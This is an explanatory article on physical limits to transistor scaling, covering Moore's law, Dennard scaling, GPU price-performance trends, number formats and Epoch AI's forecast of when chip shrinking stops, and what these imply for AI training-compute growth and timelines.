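# Physical limits on chip scaling and their effect on AI timelines

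## Transistors, Moore's law and the computation behind AI

Chip scaling means shrinking the transistors on a computer chip so that each generation does more work for the same money and power. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a large AI processor holds about a hundred billion or more. AI systems have improved largely because developers trained them with more and more computation, and part of that increase in computation came from smaller transistors. Transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, because atoms have a fixed size and heat disturbs any switch that uses too little energy. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability (an AI timeline) therefore has to decide how much these limits matter.

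### How a transistor computes

The transistors in a processor are field-effect transistors. Each has two regions of silicon that conduct well, the source and the drain, with a strip called the channel between them. A thin insulator separates the channel from an electrode called the gate. While the gate voltage is low, an energy barrier in the channel keeps nearly all electrons in the source. Raising the gate voltage past a threshold voltage lowers the barrier, and electrons flow to the drain. In the newest chips, the channel is a stack of thin ribbons, and the gate surrounds each ribbon on every side. According to Intel (2026), this arrangement improves control and reduces the current that leaks through when the transistor is off.

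Chip designers use two complementary kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor turns on when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type turns on when its gate voltage is low. Suppose a p-type transistor connects an output wire to the power supply, an n-type connects the same wire to ground, and both gates share one input. A high input then pulls the output low, and a low input pulls it high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, this pair computes NOT. Only one of the transistors drives the output at a time, so the circuit uses energy almost only when its output changes. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the energy of a change as CV², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge needed to raise the output by one volt.

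A few more transistors make a circuit with two inputs. Engineers call these circuits logic gates, which are different from the gate of a single transistor. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if they differ. Together they add two binary digits. The XOR gate gives the digit of the sum and the AND gate gives the carry, so 1 + 1 yields 0, carry 1. A row of slightly larger adders, each passing its carry to the next, adds whole numbers, and multiplication is a series of shifted additions. A chip with more transistors can fit more of these arithmetic circuits working in parallel.

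Factories print the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many chips. In photolithography, ultraviolet light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then carve the pattern into the layer beneath (Constantin, *The Transistor Cliff*). The factory repeats this with a new mask for each layer. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes an early process with four masks. Dennard's team grew the insulator, deposited silicon and cut it into gates, then fired arsenic atoms at the wafer to form sources and drains, with each gate shielding the channel under it. They then added a layer of insulation, contact holes and metal wiring. Modern chips need far more layers. The "3 nm" process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has 15 layers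 of metal wiring alone (Jones, *IEDM 2022*, 2023).

One exposure prints an enormous number of transistors at once, so a wafer with a given number of layers costs roughly the same to process however many transistors it holds. A factory that fits twice as many transistors into the same area therefore nearly halves the cost of each.

### Moore's law

Adding components to a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 and observed that it had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by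 1975.

The familiar two-year figure came ten years later. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less area on isolation and wiring. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

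Moore's law now usually refers to this second version, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated it as a schedule to keep. The law is about the number of transistors, and the forum series *Transformative AI and Compute* warns against reading it as a claim about speed. Constantin cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, even though the number per chip kept rising. People who disagree about whether Moore's law is dead may therefore be measuring different things.

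### Dennard scaling and why it ended

Moore had remarked in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rule for shrinking a transistor, which is to divide all its dimensions and voltages by a factor κ (kappa) and multiply the concentration of added impurities by κ. The electric field inside, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

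Current I therefore falls by a factor of κ. Capacitance C also falls by κ, because the area shrinks by κ² while the insulator gets thinner by κ. Switching time is proportional to VC/I, so it falls by κ. Power is VI and falls by κ², as does area, so power per unit area does not change. Dennard and colleagues checked the rule with κ = 5 by comparing transistors whose insulators were 100 nm and 20 nm thick. The measured curves matched once they had rescaled the axes by five.

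A typical generation had a scaling factor κ of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors per unit area. The energy of one switching event, CV², fell by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7. A chip could thus do 2.7 times as much switching per second as its predecessor on the same power, without producing more heat.

The 1974 paper also noted that shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply. At room temperature, some electrons always have enough energy to cross the barrier and leak through a transistor that is off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage. Thresholds started near 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, and designers lowered them with each generation until, at the "90 nm" node, leakage took a noticeable share of the chip's power. Designers then nearly stopped lowering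 the threshold. The supply voltage had to stay well above it to keep the transistors fast, so it nearly stopped falling too.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | κ² (2.0) | κ² (2.0) |
| Switching time | 1/κ (0.7) | 1/κ (0.7) |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ (0.36) | 1/κ (0.7) |
| Power per unit area at full speed | 1 | κ² (2.0) |
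| Switching per second at fixed power | κ³ (2.7) | κ (1.4) |

The right-hand column is idealised, since voltages did fall slightly afterwards, but it shows how much was lost. Transistors kept getting smaller, while the gain per generation at fixed power dropped from 2.7 to 1.4.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising at about the same time; Constantin dates the plateau to 2004. Leakage was part of the reason, but designers had also spent the 1990s raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. They did this by cutting each instruction into ever shorter stages, which increased power use. By the National Research Council's figures, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 would have been in the same manufacturing technology, but drew 23 times the power. Chips were by then approaching 130 watts, roughly the most that air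 cooling can remove, so manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several slower, more energy-efficient processors on each chip.

Many programs gain little from that change because their steps have to run in order. Training an AI model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and the partial results do not depend on one another. It therefore suits graphics processors (GPUs), which contain thousands of small arithmetic units. The end of rising clock speeds harmed AI much less than it harmed ordinary software, though the slower fall in energy per operation affects both.

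### What "2 nm" means

Manufacturers sell each generation of their technology as a process node with a name such as "2 nm". The name once referred to a length on the chip. Since about the 22 and 28 nm generation, it has not matched any physical dimension, including gate length, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out.

TSMC's "2 nm" process went into mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). It competes with Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. Intel (2026) said at a June conference that 18A's gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is 50 nm. The tightest wires have a pitch of 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. Manufacturers disclose less about the length of the gate. The encyclopedia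 article *2 nm process* gives 12 nm for one announced chip in the 2 nm class, and the others are probably similar.

Gate pitch is much larger than gate length because it must also leave room for the electrical contact and the insulating spacers beside the gate. Shortening the gate alone may therefore save little area. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel's researchers have built transistors with 6 nm gates at a pitch of 45 nm.

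Node names mislead most when forecasters use them in calculations. If the names of Intel 3 and its successor, Intel 18A, referred to lengths of 3 and 1.8 nm, density would have risen by a factor of (3/1.8)², or 2.8. Intel reports a factor of 1.3. The gate pitch did not change, and the pitch of the tightest wires grew slightly, from 30 to 32 nm, which was possible because Intel had moved the power lines to the back of the wafer. The gain came from shorter cells, the standard blocks of a few transistors from which designers assemble a chip. The height of the densest cells fell from 210 to 160 nm, a ratio of 1.3. An estimate of hardware progress should start from transistor density, or preferably measured performance, rather than node names.

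### From chips to training compute

Computation in AI is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and the two terms are easy to confuse in print. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes.

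Constantin writes training compute as the product of training time, the number of processor cores, the peak speed of each and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. For forecasting it helps to replace the number and speed of the chips with what they cost:

> training compute = money spent on chips for the run × price-performance × running time × utilisation

Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar of chips buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice, stays well below 100 percent because processors wait for data from memory and from each other. Constantin gives a range of 30 to 75 percent, and researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed about a third in a 2020 forecast that *Transformative AI and Compute* examines.

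To apply the formula to illustrative round numbers, if $1 billion of chips at 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at a utilisation of one third, they would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Only part of the chips' $1 billion price should be charged to the run, because they remain useful afterwards. An accountant would spread the price over their service life. If that is four years, a 100-day run uses about 7 percent of it, and its share of the price is $68 million. A forecaster can start from either figure, but must multiply the $1 billion by the 100-day running time or the $68 million by the four-year service life. Using the wrong time produces an error of a factor of about 15 in this example. Neither figure includes electricity, the part of the budget that energy efficiency affects directly.

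Better algorithms do the same job with fewer operations, which a count of FLOP doesn't measure. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the algorithms' efficiency relative to a base year. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute* treats effective compute as the product of developers' spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

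Smaller transistors mainly improve price-performance, and other factors can compensate if it falls short. If price-performance in some future year were a tenth of what a forecaster had assumed, a developer could still reach the same effective compute with ten times the money or with algorithms ten times as efficient, though neither is certain to be available in time. The question for AI timelines is therefore how far the date of advanced AI would move if price-performance grew more slowly or faster than it has until now.

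## Measuring hardware progress and splitting it by source

Published growth rates for AI chips range from about 30 to 138 percent a year. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the higher to a factor of 76, so the choice of rate can affect a forecast more than any physical limit. The rates are based on mostly the same chips, but they differ because people measure performance differently and divide it by different quantities.

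### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | How far have manufacturers shrunk the transistor? | Extra transistors may add little speed |
| FLOP/s per chip | How many chips does a job need? | Larger chips, higher power, shorter numbers |
| FLOP/J | How much computation can a power supply support? | Rated power differs from real power; shorter numbers |
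| FLOP/s per dollar | How much computation does a budget buy? | Sellers' margins; shorter numbers |

A forecast of training compute usually needs the last of these, price-performance, because that is the term in the formula. Energy efficiency matters more if developers run short of electricity before they run short of money.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to 102 chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, released between 2007 and 2025. Speed per chip in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62 percent a year. Prices grew 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew 41 percent. The per-dollar figure is less reliable because Nvidia rarely publishes prices and the team had to drop about a third of the chips. For the fastest chip of each year, speed grew 69 percent a year but speed per watt grew only 55 percent,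 because rated power rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier found slower growth. Its 2023 *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times of 2.3 years for speed, 2.1 years for price-performance and 3.0 years for energy efficiency, or about 35, 39 and 26 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's wider mix of chips, some of them seldom used, and to its separate trends for ordinary circuits and for circuits that multiply matrices. Pooling the two, as Del Sozzo's team did, makes more sense for AI because developers will use whichever circuits are fastest.

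All these rates are based on the peak speed in the manufacturer's data sheet, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* counted both and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computation.

### Margins and number formats

A chip's price-performance can improve without any advance in engineering if its price falls. In a price series from Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 gained 25 percent in performance per dollar between early 2023 and late 2025. Its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and general inflation accounts for the rest of the gain because the series uses constant dollars. Google's TPU v6e scores 2.5 times as high as Nvidia's GB300 in the same data, but part of that gap arises because the two prices are measured differently. Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts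 what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

Number formats cause larger errors. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Neural networks tolerate coarse numbers well, so chip makers keep adding shorter formats. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU, from the generation after Blackwell, at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵) in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 in 8-bit. In 4-bit arithmetic the rating is 35 for training a model and 50 for running one. Those 4-bit speeds are 3.5 and 5 times Blackwell's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin has only 62 percent more transistors than the GB300,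 a Blackwell chip.

The figure of 138 percent a year comes from "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive. In a 2024 version, speed rose from 19 teraFLOP/s on a 2016 chip to 20,000 on a 2024 chip, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first speed is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. Dividing the gain by four for the number format and by two for sparsity leaves a factor of about 130, or 84 percent a year. The newer chip is also two pieces of silicon sold as one, and adjusting for that lowers the rate to 69 percent.

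Shorter numbers save money if the model learns as well with them, but the trend can't continue for long because 4 bits can be halved only a few more times. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, recommends defining computation by a fixed reference format and counting shorter numbers as a separate efficiency gain, so that changes in how computation is counted are not mistaken for engineering progress.

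Epoch AI adjusts for number length by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. This works less well for a chip whose designers favoured short formats. Rubin, for example, would score 64 on its 16-bit speed (4 × 16), 140 on its 8-bit speed and 200 on its fastest 4-bit speed.

### Chips against spending

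Measured in these bit-operations, the average performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent). The average covers 24 chips, each weighted by the money spent on it. According to Epoch AI, growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, when most of the money was going to the H100. The average then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

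This trend is fragile because it rests on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years, or 40 percent a year. But a longer comparison also gives 49 percent a year, which supports the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much per dollar as its P100 of 2016.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year and the growth of training cost at 3.5×. Multiplying cost by price-performance gives nearly the same total:

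> 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. The logarithm of 1.49 is 0.17 and that of 3.5 is 0.54, so better chips account for 24 percent of the growth and spending for 76 percent. The chips' share ranges from 20 to 29 percent over the confidence interval for price-performance.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. The units also differ, since training compute is a count of operations at any numerical precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore gets more FLOP per dollar than the 49 percent reflects.

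A different split gives a similar answer. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the speed of each chip grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of the training run 1.53×. On a log scale, faster chips account for 27 percent of the combined growth. This is only a rough check because it ignores price, but a quarter is a reasonable working figure for the chips' share.

### Where the chips' gains came from

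Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split by source a gain of about 5,000× in the speed of a single GPU over twelve years, from the Kepler generation of 2012 to Blackwell. The factors below come from *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), and the shares are calculated from the factors' logarithms.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, 32-bit to 4-bit | 32 | 41% |
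| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors, "28 nm" to "4 nm" | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one package | 2 | 8% |

Multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Dally explained in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture at the National University of Singapore, that halving the length of both numbers cuts the energy roughly fourfold. To make 4-bit numbers accurate enough, Nvidia's format gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. It also clips rare extreme values, so that the 16 available levels lie where most of the numbers are. Dally estimated that good clipping alone is equivalent to adding almost two bits of precision.

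In the table, complex instructions correspond to specialised circuits. Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In 45 nm technology, this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiply-and-add uses 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers and add the result to a third in one instruction, so one fetch covers 128 operations. This cut the overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to 22 percent of it, and Dally puts it at about 11 percent in current chips.

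A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Nvidia's dies are already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Blackwell joins two of them. This doubles the speed of what Nvidia sells as one GPU, but it also doubles the silicon, so it does little for price-performance.

Dally had published a similar split one generation earlier. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports it as a 1,000× gain over the decade to 2023, with 16× from number formats and 2.5× from smaller transistors. The step from that generation to Blackwell therefore added a factor of about five, with 2× from 4-bit numbers, 2× from the second die and only 1.2× from the manufacturing process.

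These splits probably give smaller transistors too little credit. Dally judged their contribution by performance per watt, which leaves out the room they created for more circuits. A tensor core saves energy at any size, but a chip can hold thousands of multipliers only if they are small. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, argue that specialised circuits became attractive because density kept rising after voltages had stopped falling, which left designers with spare transistors. The retrospective *The pace of progress 4 years later* describes the effect of transistor scaling on AI speed as hard to judge, because so much of the gain came from packing many transistors into systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours.

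### What shrinking alone is worth

*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, takes a different approach. The researchers asked how much faster a chip of fixed area, about 800 mm², would run typical deep-learning work if only its transistors changed. They divided a program's running time into a share r_c limited by arithmetic, a share r_b limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrive from memory) and a share r_l limited by delays. If these parts speed up by factors s_c, s_b and s_l, then

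> speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

From "12 nm" to "3 nm", 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. The researchers held memory bandwidth fixed, so s_b is 1. For delays, they tried several powers of the 6.7-fold gain in area, and the square root gives 2.6. Large language models have shares of about 0.64 for arithmetic, 0.26 for memory bandwidth and 0.10 for delays, so the denominator is 0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039 and the speedup is 2.9. Three generations of doubling, the conventional assumption, would have given a speedup of 8. From "7 nm" to "3 nm", the same model gives a speedup of 1.45.

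To test the formula, the researchers predicted how much faster six standard programs would run on Nvidia's A100 than on the older V100. They predicted speedups of 1.8 to 2.4 times and measured 1.2 to 2.2, so the formula tends to overestimate gains. Because the test used the known speed and bandwidth of both chips, it checks the formula but not the assumptions about future transistors.

The assumption of fixed bandwidth matters most. It caps the speedup at 3.8 even if arithmetic and delays took no time. Real chips got faster memory along with more transistors, and the two gains reinforce each other. If bandwidth had also risen fourfold, the formula would give a speedup of 6.8 with the smaller transistors and 1.24 without them, so shrinking would multiply speed by 5.5 rather than 2.9. The study's figure is best read as the gain from shrinking transistors with memory bandwidth held fixed. It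 also leaves out the energy that smaller transistors save.

The researchers then asked whether better design could substitute for smaller transistors. They simulated a specialised "12 nm" chip called Galileo, which omits much of a GPU's general-purpose hardware. One version trained models 2.2 times as fast as the "7 nm" A100 on average, and a larger one 1.1 times as fast as the "5 nm" H100. Nobody has built Galileo, and simulations tend to overstate a chip's performance. Even in simulation, Galileo had only a small lead over the H100, and the larger version already used the largest die that can be printed.

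### If transistors had stopped shrinking

These results allow a rough estimate of how much progress would have been lost without shrinking. Dally's factor of 3 over twelve years is 10 percent a year. The 2.9× in *Defying Moore* comes to 13 percent a year, since Nvidia took about nine years to get from the "12 nm" class to "3 nm". A high estimate would count the whole increase in circuits per unit area as shrinking's contribution, on the grounds that specialised circuits needed the space. That increase was a factor of about 7 in nine years, or 24 percent a year.

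If transistors had not shrunk, price-performance would have grown by 20 to 35 percent a year instead of 49 (1.49/1.24 and 1.49/1.10). With spending still growing 3.5× a year, training compute would have grown 4.2× to 4.7× a year instead of 5.2×. Smaller transistors thus account for between a quarter and slightly over half of the growth in price-performance, but 6 to 13 percent of the growth in training compute.

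The reinforcing effect of faster memory is a reason to favor the upper part of that range, while the price of wafers is a reason to favor the lower part. *Defying Moore* estimates that a "3 nm" wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a "12 nm" one, and that the cost per transistor only halved between them. A developer who had stayed with older technology would have saved some of that money but needed more electricity for the same work.

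### Gains that cannot be repeated

Several of the other sources are nearly used up. The move from 32 to 4 bits took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter. Dally expects to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and notes that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average, though he concedes that the next steps will be harder. Instruction overhead offers even less, because it uses only 11 percent as much energy as the arithmetic, so removing it entirely would save about a tenth. Nvidia has also been freeing chip space by cutting back the 64-bit circuits that scientists use, but it can free that space only once.

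Manufacturers can put more dies in a package, but the buyer pays for each one. Sellers can cut their margins only until price meets cost. On the spending side, Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense. On current trends, runs would reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to buy more chips to maintain the same growth in training compute.

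John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford University, told an audience in January 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and its easy gains "largely harvested". Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, is more hopeful, but his figures also suggest smaller gains ahead. In his 2024 slides, he predicts another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity had together given a factor of 800 in the previous twelve years.

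New sources of hardware progress can appear, and forecasters have missed them before. Grace (2017) found that computing seemed to be taking twelve years to become ten times cheaper, up from four. Nvidia introduced tensor cores that same year, and at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, AI chips need less than six years for the same gain. If no comparable source appears, smaller transistors will have to supply a larger share of progress than they have in the past, and a limit on their size will matter more than the historical split suggests.

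## Estimating how small a transistor can get

Silicon atoms are about 0.24 nm apart, and the gate of a "2 nm" transistor is about 12 nm long, so it still spans about 50 atoms. That count overstates how much further transistors can shrink, because they work poorly long before they are only a few atoms long, and the parts around the gate run short of space before the gate does.

### What goes wrong as transistors shrink

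In a short channel, the gate no longer has sole control. The drain's electric field reaches in and lowers the barrier that should hold electrons back, so the transistor leaks when it is off. The reach of that field depends on the thickness of the silicon and of the insulator. For a thin sheet of silicon with a gate above and below it, the standard approximation is

> λ = √(ε_Si × t_Si × t_ox / 2ε_ox)

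where t_Si and t_ox are the two thicknesses and ε_Si/ε_ox, the ratio of the materials' permittivities, is 3 for silicon and silicon dioxide. The drain's influence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each length λ. With a 6 nm sheet and 1 nm of insulator, λ is 3 nm. In the middle of a 12 nm channel, 6 nm from the drain, the influence is down to 14 percent. In the middle of a 6 nm channel it would be 37 percent. To get back to 14 percent, a designer would have to thin the sheet to 1.5 nm, less than three repeats of the silicon crystal.

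The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast compiled by engineers from across the chip industry. Its chapter on logic, *More Moore* (2020), predicts that channel length in mass-produced chips will stop shrinking at about 12 nm because of this loss of control. Intel has already made transistors with 6 nm gates in the laboratory, and the Belgian research centre imec has put 10 nm gates on its roadmap for 2039, according to Laptop Mag's *Moore's law isn't dead*.

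Heat sets a second limit, on how sharply a transistor can turn off. The share of electrons with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E falls as exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. To cut the leakage tenfold, the gate must raise the barrier by kT × ln 10. Dividing by the electron's charge q gives the voltage:

> (kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.30 ≈ 60 mV at room temperature

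At room temperature, a gate with perfect control needs 60 mV to change the current tenfold below threshold, and a real gate needs more. If the current at threshold must be 100,000 times the current when the transistor is off, the threshold voltage has to be at least 300 mV. This rule holds for a transistor of any size, so it restricts voltage and energy more than length. However, short channels leak more because the drain voltage lowers their threshold. The 2020 IRDS gives a bound of 100 mV of barrier lowering per volt on the drain. At that bound, a 0.7 V supply lowers the threshold by 70 mV, which raises leakage about tenfold.

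Electrons can also pass through a barrier they lack the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. For a barrier of width d and height φ, the probability is roughly exp(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ), where m is the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By this formula, leakage through silicon dioxide, the original gate insulator, increases tenfold for every 0.2 nm removed. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) includes a survey of limits, in which one paper from 2000 put the thinnest practical oxide at 1.3 nm, with 0.7 nm for an ideal barrier and 0.6 nm for the roughness of its surfaces.

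The same formula gives a rough minimum channel length. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron, both reasonable for silicon, tunnelling grows tenfold for every 0.94 nm of length removed. It overtakes the leakage of hot electrons over the barrier at about 5 nm. Published estimates are lower. Epoch AI's survey includes a minimum gate length of 3 nm and a range of 1 to 3 nm for the length at which tunnelling becomes prohibitive.

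Shrinking the gate all the way to 5 nm would save little area, however, because the contacts and spacers take up most of the pitch. In the 2020 roadmap's smallest gate pitch, 38 nm, the gate takes 12 nm, the contact about 14 nm and the spacers the other 12 nm. Replacing the 12 nm gate with a 5 nm one would reduce the pitch to 31 nm and raise density by a factor of only 1.2. Contacts are hard to shrink because their resistance rises as their area falls, and the IRDS estimates that resistance on the way into and out of the channel already reduces a transistor's current by 40 percent or more.

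Random variation is the remaining obstacle. A channel measuring 12 × 6 × 20 nm contains about 72,000 silicon atoms. Designers used to set the threshold voltage by adding impurity atoms, but at a concentration of 5 × 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre, this channel would hold only seven on average. The number would vary randomly between transistors, with a standard deviation of √7, or 2.6, which is almost 40 percent of the mean. Designers now leave the channel nearly free of impurities and set the threshold with the gate metal instead. Markov warned in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) that even a few missing atoms in the insulator can change how a transistor performs.

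The edges of each part vary too. For a 12 nm gate, IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) requires three standard deviations of variation in length to be within 0.6 nm, about one repeat of the silicon crystal. Meeting this limit for nearly every transistor isn't enough. If the variation followed a bell curve, about 100 transistors on a chip with 100 billion would still be more than six standard deviations off in the harmful direction, and printing defects are more frequent than a bell curve predicts.

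Some of these defects come from the light. The most advanced factories print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose photons each carry a lot of energy, so a given dose contains few of them. At the 2020 IRDS's baseline dose of 36 millijoules per square centimetre, about 24 photons fall on each square nanometre. A square hole 18 nm wide receives 7,900 photons, with a random variation of 1.1 percent, while one 8 nm wide receives 1,600, with a variation of 2.5 percent. The coating absorbs only some of these photons. A factory can compensate with a stronger dose, but each wafer then takes longer to expose, which raises the cost of small features long before variation makes them impossible. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the dose will have to triple over four generations.

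### How Epoch AI turned a size limit into a date

Epoch AI's 2022 model estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster if transistors stopped shrinking. The team began with 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and 21 features that might explain their speed. Six features survived a check for predictability and a plausible causal link. The team kept two, process size (the number in the node name) and the number of cores, because adding others improved the fit too little to justify the complexity. The fitted equation explains 95 percent of the variation:

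> log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

In this equation, doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89 percent, and halving the process size raises it by 32 percent. Epoch AI cautions against treating the coefficients as causal effects, because the two features tend to change together. Smaller transistors also make room for more cores, so a limit on transistor size eventually stops progress in the model.

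Process size halved every 4.8 years, and the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years. The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. For process size, it samples the limit from a distribution that lies mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm. The lower end is the width of the fin, the upright strip that forms the channel, in a laboratory transistor made from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. The model allows this until a core has on the order of a million transistors, a little above the historical minimum of 600,000.

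The team repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different draws. For the fastest GPUs, the median date for process size to reach its limit was 2030, and the median date for the number of cores was 2033. Speed then levels off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The date when a typical GPU reaches the first limit can be estimated by hand. The trend line passes through 7.7 nm in 2022 and halves every 4.8 years, so it reaches 1.5 nm after 2.4 halvings, or about 11 years, in 2033. The model's median for typical GPUs is 2034, and the fastest GPUs reach the limit earlier because they use newer processes. Each factor of two in the assumed limit moves the date by 4.8 years, so limits from 3 nm to 0.7 nm give dates that span a decade.

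### Testing the model on the chips of 2026

The trend line gives 4.3 nm for a typical GPU in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a "4 nm" process and Rubin a "3 nm" one, so the process names are in line with the trend.

Transistors have not shrunk as fast as process names suggest. Epoch AI knew that process size was only a label, but used it because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors in the past. That relationship is no longer useful for forecasting. According to the journalist Dave Lammers, TSMC said at a conference in December 2024 that its "2 nm" process improved area by a factor of 1.15 over the previous one. If "3 nm" and "2 nm" were real dimensions, the factor would be 2.25. The 2020 IRDS projects that the label will halve from "1.5 nm" in 2028 to "0.7 nm equivalent" in 2034, while the gate stays at 12 nm and the tightest wiring does not change.

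A node's label can also fall below any physical limit. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes Imec's latest roadmap, which continues through A14 (2028), A10 (around 2030), A7 (2033) and A5 (2035 or 2036) to A3 in 2038. A3 stands for 0.3 nm, less than half of what the model treats as a hard boundary, but the gate pitch would be 39 nm.

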